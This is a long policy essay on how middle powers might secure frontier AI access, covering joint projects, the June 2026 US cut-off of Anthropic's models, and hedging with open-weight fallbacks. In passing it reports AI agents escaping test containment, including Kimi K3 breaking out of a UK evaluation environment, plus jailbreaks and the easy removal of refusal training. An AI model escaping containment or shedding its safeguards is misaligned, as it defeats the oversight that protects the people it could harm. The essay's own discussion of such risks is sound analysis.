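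The biggest difference is speed, and Abecassis and colleagues accept that the precedents would need significant changes to work fast enough. If the cost of a leading training run grows 2.4-fold each year, it would rise nearly sixfold during a two-year dispute over sites and voting shares. ITER, an international fusion project also cited as a precedent, has fallen years behind schedule. Leicht's single company, funded in advance, would avoid some of these delays, but governments would have to give up most of the control that usually persuades them to pay.

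Leicht prefers to compare the project to a warplane, which a state buys because it needs one, not because it expects a profit. The comparison helps justify the cost to voters, but using it means admitting that treasuries would pay for something that private investors finance in the United States.

### Whether a third frontier developer would make the world safer

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership would gain bargaining power over international AI rules even if it didn't lead the field. This is plausible, because a partnership with a frontier model could offer to slow down too, whereas a state without one can only ask the leaders to. The partnership could also publish its safety methods, or show that a carefully tested model can still sell. It would have this influence only once its models were good enough for the leaders to care about, which might be years after it started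 spending.

A joint project could also make it harder for one state to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If three groups had comparable systems, each would find it harder to dominate the others. Abecassis and colleagues add that a model owned by several governments would be harder to withhold from everyone else, because the owners would have different interests. But Leicht's design weakens this protection, because it gives the company as much freedom as possible and leaves a few representatives to supervise engineers who know far more than they do.

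The main objection on safety grounds is that another developer is another possible source of an accident. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that the existing developers have a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous system. A new project has a 2% chance of doing so independently. The total risk is then:

*1 − (0.80 × 0.98) = 21.6%*

To bring the total back to 20%, the new project would have to reduce the existing developers' risk from 20% to about 18.4%, a relative cut of 8%. Any further reduction would make the world safer. If the leaders responded to a new rival by shortening their tests, the project would also have to offset the risk this added.

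Whether it could do so would depend partly on how careful it was. Abecassis and colleagues want a commitment to responsible development, which they think would attract researchers uneasy about the existing companies. Yet ECFR observes that most middle powers currently care more about innovation than regulation, and suggests cooperating on development first. A project founded out of fear of falling behind would face the same pressure to hurry as its rivals. It would also need to contain its agents during tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic have failed to do despite having much more experience.

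Publishing the model would add a different risk. Some supporters want a "fast follower", a project that stays a few months behind the leaders and releases open-weight models. Leicht objects that this would put the United States on a deadline. If the follower were always four months behind, defenders would have four months to protect hospitals and power grids from each new capability before any terrorist could download it. He also doubts that following is cheap. A follower that does all its own research needs nearly as much money as a leader, and one that learns from the leaders' models needs access to them.

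South Korea's results suggest that a country can follow the AI leaders fairly cheaply for now, at least on benchmarks. National models probably don't add much to the danger, because attackers can already download better ones from China. They also do little to change what the leaders build. They affect safety mostly by giving a country engineers who have trained a large model and can therefore test foreign ones, advise regulators and recognise implausible safety claims.

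The money has other uses too. If the EU, Canada and Australia divided the $500 billion in proportion to GDP, Australia's share would be about $36 billion over four years, roughly 600 times the new funding for the next stage of its cyber strategy. A government that took even 1% of its share from cyber security or pandemic preparation would give up a great deal of protection for a project that could fail. The money needn't come from those budgets, though, and a government that expects superintelligence soon may think better cyber defences are of little use.

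Europe could start with the less expensive steps and decide later whether to build a joint model. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* lists investment in the science of AI safety as an immediate action for Europe and partnership with other middle powers as a foundation. It places a "CERN for AI" with enough computing power for frontier work under long-term positioning. In that order, Europe would have people able to judge whether a joint model was safe before anyone had to decide whether to build it. But by then the price may have risen beyond what the coalition can pay.

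## Relying on an ally for access to frontier AI

Countries that don't build a frontier model can still buy access to one. Chatham House argues that the most coherent course for many middle powers is to "align", committing fully to American or Chinese technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. But access to American models depends on the US government, which in June 2026 cut American allies off from the best ones for nearly three weeks.

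### The case for dependence

An American developer's investors have already paid to train its models, and foreign customers pay only for what they use. Forethought thinks these customers could also keep most of the value, though it offers this as a hope. Competition between developers with similar products would push prices down. A model also earns little without factories, skilled workers and trusted suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. Foreign customers would probably not keep most of the value if one developer got far enough ahead to set its own price.

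Relying on an ally is also quick. Chatham House thinks it can be the most rational choice for states that face acute security threats or lack technical capacity, because they get the best systems without spending years building their own. Its main example is the United Arab Emirates, which became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre programme, and gained access to advanced models.

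The security benefits of frontier AI can reach countries without access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. By early June the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). When a company fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer. If ten countries each built a model to search the same program, they would mostly find the same flaws.

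The United States also shares its allies' interest in preventing an AI disaster, since a system that escaped human control would endanger Americans too. Close allies can help test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, was among the groups that tried to break the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release.

Whether these benefits outweigh the risk of losing access depends mainly on how long a cut-off lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country saves €20 billion a year by buying American models instead of joining a frontier project, and loses €100 million for each day without the best models. Buying is cheaper as long as the country loses access for fewer than 200 days a year. Falling back on an older model would reduce the loss, while a cut-off during a wave of cyber attacks could cost far more than €100 million a day.

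### Company programmes and government agreements

Some allied organisations get the most capable models through company programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Anthropic requires members to meet its security standards and gives priority to those whose software or services many people rely on. It estimates that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

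Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes broader agreements that the US has signed with India, on digital infrastructure and "pro-innovation regulation", and with Japan, partly on critical materials for AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House set out its American AI Exports Program. It would connect partner countries' leading AI companies to American technology, finance purchases through bodies such as the Export-Import Bank, and send volunteers to help governments use AI in public services.

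Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains and critical minerals, requires more of its members. The EU and several European governments joined in late June, while Washington was still blocking their access to Anthropic's best models. When The National asked about the apparent contradiction, the State Department replied that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" (*OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026).

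Cooperation continued in mid-November, when the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). At about the same time, the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and began requiring licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Allies are in a much better position than those countries, but supply chain agreements haven't given them a right to use American models.

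### The June 2026 cut-off

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would give about 150 more organisations, in more than fifteen countries, access to Mythos Preview. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reported that they included organisations in France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also due to join.

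A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse such as hacking. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and only selected partners could use it.

Amazon then warned the government that people could "jailbreak" the model, or get round its safeguards. On Friday 12 June, at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

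Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and said the jailbreak it had seen exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order came just before a G7 summit in Evian, France. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans wouldn't buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also led talks on giving allies access through "trusted partners". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney,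 was milder. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify.

American companies also objected. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the order deprived defenders of their best tools. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day, and on 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use it too, so a French engineer at a listed American power company had access, but engineers at a power company in France did not.

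On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. The company said it didn't want such limits to become permanent. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials were approving access one customer at a time.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The government later also lifted its limits on GPT-5.6. But on 1 July the European Commission was still in talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. According to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commission was using a specialised OpenAI security model in the meantime.

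### How much the cut-off reveals about American intentions

The episode shows that the US government can cut off its allies' access to a frontier model within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary plans for supplier failure didn't cover this, because the supplier was working normally and had no legal way to restore the service.

The order doesn't show that Washington was targeting its allies. Lutnick's stated worry was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order also locked out Anthropic's own foreign staff, so it looks more like a rushed attempt to close every route to the models than a policy towards Europe. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order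 had no interagency review and didn't need one, S&P Global (2026) reports, so the diplomats who handle relations with allies may have had no formal chance to object.

Allies still suffered the effects, and Britain's failed request shows that a close relationship wasn't enough to get an exemption once the order was in force. The US government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had blacklisted for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute may have made officials less patient, but it can't explain why they also limited OpenAI's release.

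An 18-day interruption also doesn't show that future cut-offs will last. In the earlier example, an interruption that long would cost the country €1.8 billion, less than a tenth of what it saved that year. However, this order may have ended quickly because it hurt Americans. Dean Ball, a former White House official, said users should expect to have to prove their citizenship, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. If developers build such checks, Washington could cut off foreigners without interrupting American companies, and fewer American executives would have reason to protest.

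The government's legal authority to restrict remote access is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A bill in Congress would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the order, but a victory would help foreign users only until Congress changed the law. Officials may not even need an order, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

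The government has left itself free to change who gets access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of trusted partners "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which organisations would get the newest models, although a White House official denied that the White House approves releases. By October the administration had a framework for reviewing models but hadn't published it. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

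### The Vassal's Wager

An interruption of a few weeks is minor compared with what an ally might face if the United States built a superintelligence. Some forecasters expect the leader's advantage to keep growing once AI does most AI research, because the best AI would also make the fastest improvements. They use the term "Vassal's Wager" for a middle power's decision to join one leading state and hope that it wins. They would prefer a coalition to prevent the race.

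The wager pays off only if several things go right:

*chance of success = W × A × S*

The chance of success is W × A × S, where W is the chance that the patron reaches advanced AI first, A is the chance that it avoids catastrophe on the way, and S is the chance that it then respects its ally's sovereignty. With invented values of 70%, 80% and 75%, the chance of success is 42%.

That figure doesn't by itself make the wager a bad choice. If a superintelligence escaped human control, it would harm neutral countries as well as allies, so every strategy faces that part of the risk. A low value of A counts against the wager only if the country could have raised A by doing something else, or if helping its patron lowers A.

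#### Whether the patron avoids catastrophe

American leaders have strong reasons to avoid losing control of their own systems, and the June order shows that they are willing to stop a release. But they acted because they feared foreign intelligence services, which is a reason to keep a model away from foreigners, not to build it more carefully. A government could control every foreign customer's access and still miss an accident during internal testing, like the Hugging Face break-in.

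An ally's help could make an accident more or less likely. Forethought wants middle powers to help the United States beat China, partly by supplying chips. As with the export controls on ASML, a larger American lead could allow more caution or just faster development.

Relying on the United States could also fail because of war. If China expected an American superintelligence to threaten its survival, it might attack before the system was ready. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that analysts disagree widely about how likely this is. Allies that hosted American data centres or military bases could become targets, while neutral countries would have a better chance of staying out of the fighting.

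#### Whether it respects its allies afterwards

The optimistic argument is that the United States would gain little from dominating its allies. Forethought suggests the country could become as rich and secure as it liked without controlling others, and would benefit from their cooperation. The United States might also value its reputation.

Patell and Guest explain why such arguments may not reassure other governments. They write about American promises to adversaries, but the two problems they describe also apply to allies. The "power shift" problem is that a state's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it will behave once it no longer needs anyone's help. Allies can now punish a broken promise by withholding trade or military bases, but those penalties might matter little to a country with a decisive strategic advantage. The "type shift" problem is that a state's intentions can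 change, because voters replace its leaders and power can change the leaders themselves.

Allies start with more trust than adversaries do, but they may have less bargaining power, because the United States has a strong motive to reassure a nuclear-armed rival that might attack and no such motive to reassure Canada or Japan. A patron could also damage an ally's sovereignty without invading, by making access to frontier AI depend on the ally's trade policy or AI laws.

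Patell and Guest stress that nobody knows whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If AI progress levels off, or other countries catch up, the patron only has to keep its promise until then. Relying on the patron would then be less dangerous, but a government has to decide whether to do so before it knows if either will happen.

### Mutual dependence

A promise is more credible if breaking it is expensive. Patell and Guest apply a standard idea from the study of international relations, which a short calculation can illustrate. Let G be what a state gains by breaking a promise, C a penalty it suffers only if it breaks the promise, and S a sum it has already spent to show good faith:

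*payoff from breaking the promise: G − C − S*

*payoff from keeping it: −S*

S is the same in both cases, so it can't affect the choice. A state that planned to betray its allies would still be willing to pay for a summit or a joint research centre first. The promise holds only if C is larger than G, and a decisive strategic advantage could make G enormous.

Forethought's proposals are mostly ways to raise C. Allies could use so much American AI that developers depend on their business, invest heavily in those developers, support American foreign policy, and keep supplying chips. The first two put pressure on companies rather than on the government. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign customers in June but still had to cut them off. Customers and shareholders can lobby for access, which may shorten a cut-off, but only the government can issue an export licence.

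Withholding chips would put pressure on the government itself, but it would also seriously harm the suppliers, and the threat would weaken if a superintelligence helped design replacements.

Forethought therefore suggests eventually taking the drastic step of giving allies "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. Allies could then impose a large penalty even after the United States no longer needed their chips. But a US government determined to keep its freedom would refuse, or agree and secretly build data centres without the switches. An ally would also have to be willing to attack the world's strongest military power, and a hacker who took over a switch could do the same damage.

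### Access guarantees and data centres on allied soil

Chatham House recommends formal agreements between governments that set out access guarantees, each side's obligations and the conditions for suspending them. It also advises allies to keep enough expertise to judge what they are buying and a way to leave the arrangement, an approach it calls "informed dependence".

An agreement with a developer alone would not have helped in June, because a company can't break an export order to honour a contract. An agreement with the US government could have helped, for example by exempting named agencies and hospitals or requiring a week's notice. British officials could then have pointed to an existing commitment instead of asking for a favour during a crisis. Such a guarantee is most useful when a government acts in haste without considering its allies.

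An access agreement protects allies much less from a government that deliberately cuts them off than from one that does so without considering them. Governments usually suspend such agreements on national security grounds, and the government providing access decides what its security requires. American policy can also change with the president. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access to American AI technology. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

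Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance, Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because no American assurance of access was fully credible.

Forethought proposes that allies host secure data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access. Hosting would give allies a physical asset they could use as leverage. Developers would also benefit, because having computers abroad would strengthen their position against their own government.

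The June order shows the weakness of this plan, because the order restricted access based on who was using the model, regardless of where the computers were. Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, said Anthropic had asked it to remove access for "all users in all regions". A data centre in Norway or Japan run by an American company would also have had to comply.

The host government could send in the police to seize the building and its chips, but the developer might have deleted or encrypted the model. Even a working copy would receive no updates, and the United States could respond by stopping sales of new chips. The threat of losing valuable computers might deter the United States from a short or careless cut-off, but not if it expected to be far ahead by the time the ally had the stolen model running.

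A stronger arrangement would put something valuable out of the patron's reach in advance. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. For an ally, the asset could be a copy of the model, which a neutral party would release if the United States cut off access without justification. This would raise C without depending on anyone's anger or courage. But the United States would have to trust the neutral party with one of its most sensitive secrets, and the copy would lose value with each new model.

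### Models that refuse to attack allies

The most ambitious proposal is to build the promise into the AI. Forethought wants a superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States crush middle powers, even on the president's orders. Patell and Guest suggest starting with model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. A developer could add a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty and train the model to follow it.

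A determined government could change the training. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo the usual methods of making it refuse requests. Allies would need to check that the published model behaves as promised, that nobody has altered it since, and that no secret model exists without the restriction. The last check might require them to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

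The restriction would also have to cover the model's inventions and successors. A model that refused to plan an attack might still help design a material or machine that another system could use in an attack. It might also help build a new model without the restriction, unless the restriction ruled that out too.

Forethought acknowledges that a fully binding version would require the United States to be unable to retrain the AI, turn it off, replace it or bomb its data centres. Verifying this would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting software. Such an arrangement would also conflict with safety, because people would have to give up the power to correct the AI or shut it down.

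A weaker version avoids that problem. Forethought says allies should press now for openness about the specifications of AI used in the US government, and for military AI that obeys international law. These rules wouldn't stop a determined president, but officials would have to remove them first, which could warn other governments.

The Trump administration would probably resist even this. It blacklisted Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with its models, and Mondaq reports that it has proposed contract terms that would let it use the AI it buys as it chooses. Allies are more likely to get smaller concessions, such as notice of new restrictions and exemptions for hospitals and cyber agencies. Forethought expects allies' leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, so they have reason to ask while American developers still need chips from them.

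## Hedging between suppliers and between great powers

A country that can't get a firm promise of access from Washington can keep alternatives ready in case it loses that access, which scholars of international relations call hedging. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, compares hedging to insurance because a state accepts a disadvantage now, such as the expense of a second supplier or a partner's irritation, to keep options that an early commitment would close off.

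An aligned state commits to one side in return for access and protection. A neutral state takes no part in the rivalry. A hedging state stays involved with both sides, or keeps alternatives to its main partner, and delays decisions it couldn't reverse. Tran thinks that staying out of such rivalries has become harder since the Cold War, because countries are now tied into global networks of trade, technology and finance. Hedging has drawbacks, so it is worthwhile only when the future is uncertain. A government that knew which power would win the AI race, and trusted that power completely, could avoid those drawbacks by aligning with it.

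Technical hedging means using several models, keeping open weights and owning some inference capacity. Diplomatic hedging means keeping ties with both leading states, as Kazakhstan did by joining both an American-led and a Chinese-led group on AI. A state can do one without the other. Chatham House uses Japan, a close American ally, as an example of hedging because it combines American chips, clouds and frontier models with domestic telecoms companies and Japanese-language models for government services. But technical choices can cause diplomatic trouble, since a ministry that runs a Chinese model to guard against an American export order may annoy Washington.

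### Two suppliers under one government

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country buys AI from two companies, and each has a 10% chance of cutting it off in any year. If the two events are independent, the chance of losing both is:

*0.10 × 0.10 = 1%*

If both companies answer to the same government, the risks of losing them aren't independent. Suppose there is a 9% chance of an export order covering both, and each company has about a 1% chance of stopping its service for its own reasons. The chance of losing a given supplier is then about 10%, but the chance of losing both is just over 9%.

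A second supplier is worth much more if it is under a different government from the first. If losing all access would cost the country €10 billion, relying on a single supplier leaves an expected loss of €1 billion a year. An independent second supplier cuts that to €100 million, so the country could pay up to €900 million a year for it. A second supplier under the same government as the first is worth only about €100 million a year.

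The June 2026 cut-off was closer to the correlated case. Two weeks after the US government's order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its newest models at that government's request. A Chinese supplier would be less exposed to American orders, but Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, points out that Chinese companies also answer to their home government. The two governments would rarely cut off the same customer for the same reason, though a war between them could interrupt American and Chinese services at once.

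An open-weight model on the country's own computers would keep running even if either government ordered a cutoff. If the model had a 10% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, adding it to the two American suppliers would cut the chance of losing all AI access from about 9% to 0.9%.

### What each layer of protection costs

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that buyers can guard against the risk that a supplier raises its prices or offers a weaker model for the same money. They can use software that lets them switch models, and sign data centre contracts that don't tie them to one developer.

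A supplier might also ration its service because it wants the computing power for training or for customers at home. Leicht compares this to oil producers restricting supply. Nobody can stockpile AI capability, so he recommends buying from data centres in several countries with different owners. Gupta describes a less visible form of rationing, where the supplier slows the service, lowers its accuracy or substitutes an older model while denying that anything has changed. A customer would need its own testers to detect this.

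Leicht recommends preparing for a complete cut-off with high-security data centres for national security work and contracts that let developers' models run there. European allies could also keep a company like Mistral in business as a joint fallback. He doesn't think a country can remove this risk entirely, because an economy that ran only on its own models and computers in peacetime would go bankrupt before the emergency came.

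Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight model on domestic servers. Contracts should require suppliers to give notice of a withdrawal, where buyers can negotiate this, and operators of critical systems should regularly practise switching to the fallback. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

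Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for the domestic layers. A data centre that runs models for government and critical infrastructure costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and independent testing and staff training cost tens of millions a year. Many middle powers could afford all of this, but these layers wouldn't be enough to keep the whole economy running. Leicht warns that building enough domestic computing power to do that would require serious trade-offs.

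Making different suppliers' products work together adds to the cost of hedging. Chatham House notes that a hedging government may have to combine American clouds, European privacy tools, Chinese hardware and its own models. That takes skilled engineers and purchasing rules that require common formats. Without them, a ministry can gradually become tied to one supplier as its data and staff training come to fit that supplier's products.

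A fallback can also do harm if a government protects it too eagerly. Leicht fears that states will push businesses to use inferior national models so that those models have customers. He jokes that French civil servants start meetings by struggling with the state's own video software, then give up and telephone. Having to use second-rate AI every day would cost an economy far more than the data centre did.

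### How far behind the fallback would be

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from November 2025.

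The lag may widen again. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when AISI recorded some of its largest jumps, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These results cover only cyber skills. Tran cites a broader estimate that open models trail closed ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One measured how far the model could get towards exploiting each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it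 on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. The testers gave the models initial access to the network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target. The American models ran without safeguards, so their results show what they can do rather than what a public user would get.

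A fallback at this level would be good enough for much defensive work. Woodward and Rogoyski say that sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first often don't need a frontier model. The fallback would be less useful to a national cyber agency racing a better-equipped attacker to find new flaws.

An open-weight fallback can be cheap per task but still needs a lot of hardware. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, so a government would need to buy the computers as well as download the weights to have a working fallback.

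### Dependence on Chinese releases

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and developers in countries that compete with China already build on them. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the Japanese company Rakuten used DeepSeek V3 as the base for a large model that Japan's government helped fund. Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an investor's estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

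China may restrict future releases. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the weights and core technology of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would count as one of these if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. Kimi K3 is over the parameter threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, covering only models trained on data China considers important. It also reports that the rules would exempt technology that is already public and simplify procedures for open-source exports, for example through automatic licences.

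The proposal could weaken the hedge, though it wouldn't necessarily end open releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it doesn't cover remote access to models through a developer's servers. If licences became hard to get, foreign customers could still rent Chinese models but couldn't keep their own copies, leaving them with a second supplier that could cut them off. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the list as a proposal, although exporters already had to register transfers of the listed technologies.

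Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance open-source AI with "security and controllability", both of which President Xi Jinping called for in July.

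The United States could also weaken the hedge. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If it pressed its allies to adopt them, it could both cut a country off from American models and limit that country's use of the main alternative. Chatham House advises Britain not to copy such a ban, because it would most hurt small companies that can't afford American prices.

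As a remedy, Woodward and Rogoyski propose storing lawfully obtained weights domestically, with enough computers to run them. But if new releases stopped, a copy six months behind the frontier would be about eighteen months behind a year later.

### Misuse of open weights

Attackers can download the same model that a government keeps as insurance. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the British and American tests. AISI explains that once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. Ding and Anderson cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

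A government that keeps a copy of the weights adds almost nothing to this danger, since they are already public. But relying on open weights gives it a reason to encourage new releases and oppose limits on them, which could increase the danger. A shorter lag improves the fallback but gives defenders less time to prepare.

Chinese developers have begun to separate offensive from defensive cyber uses. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Tencent and Moonshot are weaker at offense and better at defense. Such models could still handle a ministry's documents and routine security work, though they might be less help in finding flaws before attackers do. A state that runs its own model also has to contain it. Kimi K3 broke out of one of the British institute's test environments, though it didn't try to break into other companies' websites.

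### South Korea, Singapore and India

Tran studies diplomatic hedging by three "technological swing states", countries with enough technical capacity to matter to both leading powers and enough flexibility to deal with both. Neither power can verify what the other's AI systems do, so Tran argues that audits and certificates from trusted third countries become valuable.

South Korea relies mainly on delay. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it is also an American ally. When American export controls threatened Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China, Seoul obtained waivers that let them keep importing American equipment without a licence for each shipment. The waivers gave the companies time to plan investments worth billions of dollars, but in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw them. Tran also counts it as a gain that the Biden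 administration's chip rule placed South Korea among the most trusted countries, although Washington soon dropped the rule.

Singapore works with the United States, China and the EU on different subjects without committing to any of the three. Tran thinks it can do this more easily than South Korea because its strengths are in data centres, undersea cables and technical standards, which are easier to redirect than chip factories. Yet Washington added Singapore and four other countries to its chip licensing rules in November 2026. The US Bureau of Industry and Security cited "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt, so Amazon's data centres in Singapore could keep receiving chips more easily than a local company's.

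India tries to mediate by changing what governments discuss. At the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, it shifted discussion of AI from security towards development and inclusion, and Tran says this language reappeared in later negotiations. India also takes part in American-led technology groups while speaking for developing countries, which might make it a useful go-between if Washington and Beijing negotiated a treaty. Tran doesn't show that any developer changed a model because of India's efforts.

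Tran acknowledges that the three strategies can overlap and may not be deliberate, and doesn't claim to have proved what causes influence. The study includes no country whose hedging failed outright, so it can't show how often hedging works. The study's best evidence concerns time and trade. South Korea kept its factories supplied for longer but had no say in how American or Chinese developers tested their models.

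### The United Arab Emirates and the threat to switch

The United Arab Emirates had more to bargain with than most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. But when it negotiated a huge data centre campus with the United States, it still had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. It therefore gave up some of its ability to hedge between the two powers in exchange for access to American chips.

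The data centres also brought physical risk. Gupta reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon's facilities in Bahrain and the Emirates during the US-Iran war that began in February 2026. A country that keeps all its fallback computers at one site could lose them to a similar attack.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that India, France and Japan would have a stronger bargaining position if they built up AI capabilities together, because they could threaten to switch to open-weight models or European chip designs whenever Washington restricted access. The threat is credible only if switching would hurt them less than giving in. Better open models make the threat more credible, but for now the countries would run them mostly on American chips, which Washington can also withhold. Each country would also be tempted to make a separate deal, as countries did over tariffs.

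### Whether hedging changes how developers build frontier AI

Hedging mainly reduces a country's exposure. If a country lost access to its AI supplier during a cyber attack, a fallback could keep its AI-assisted defences running, which would make harm less likely and less severe. But the fallback doesn't affect how carefully OpenAI or DeepSeek trains its next model.

Hedging could influence development indirectly by making retaliation less costly. Suppose the EU expected to lose €10 billion if Washington answered a fine on an American developer by cutting off access to the developer's models. If a tested fallback reduced that loss to €2 billion, the Commission could impose the fine more easily. Large customers that can switch suppliers could also demand incident reports before signing a contract. Both effects depend on governments using their new freedom to press for safety, whereas most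 of the bargaining so far has been over chips, prices and access.

American allies could also increase risk by buying more services from Chinese developers. The extra revenue would help those developers keep up, and American companies might shorten their safety tests in response. Downloading free models would add less pressure, because it brings developers little money. A government can limit this pressure by keeping open-weight models as a backup and buying from companies that let outsiders test their models.

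Delay is most useful to a government that doesn't know how fast AI will advance, since it can wait for better evidence before committing billions to a patron or a frontier project. If superintelligence arrived within a few years, hedging would do little to reduce the main danger unless the government also used the delay to seek limits on the companies building it.

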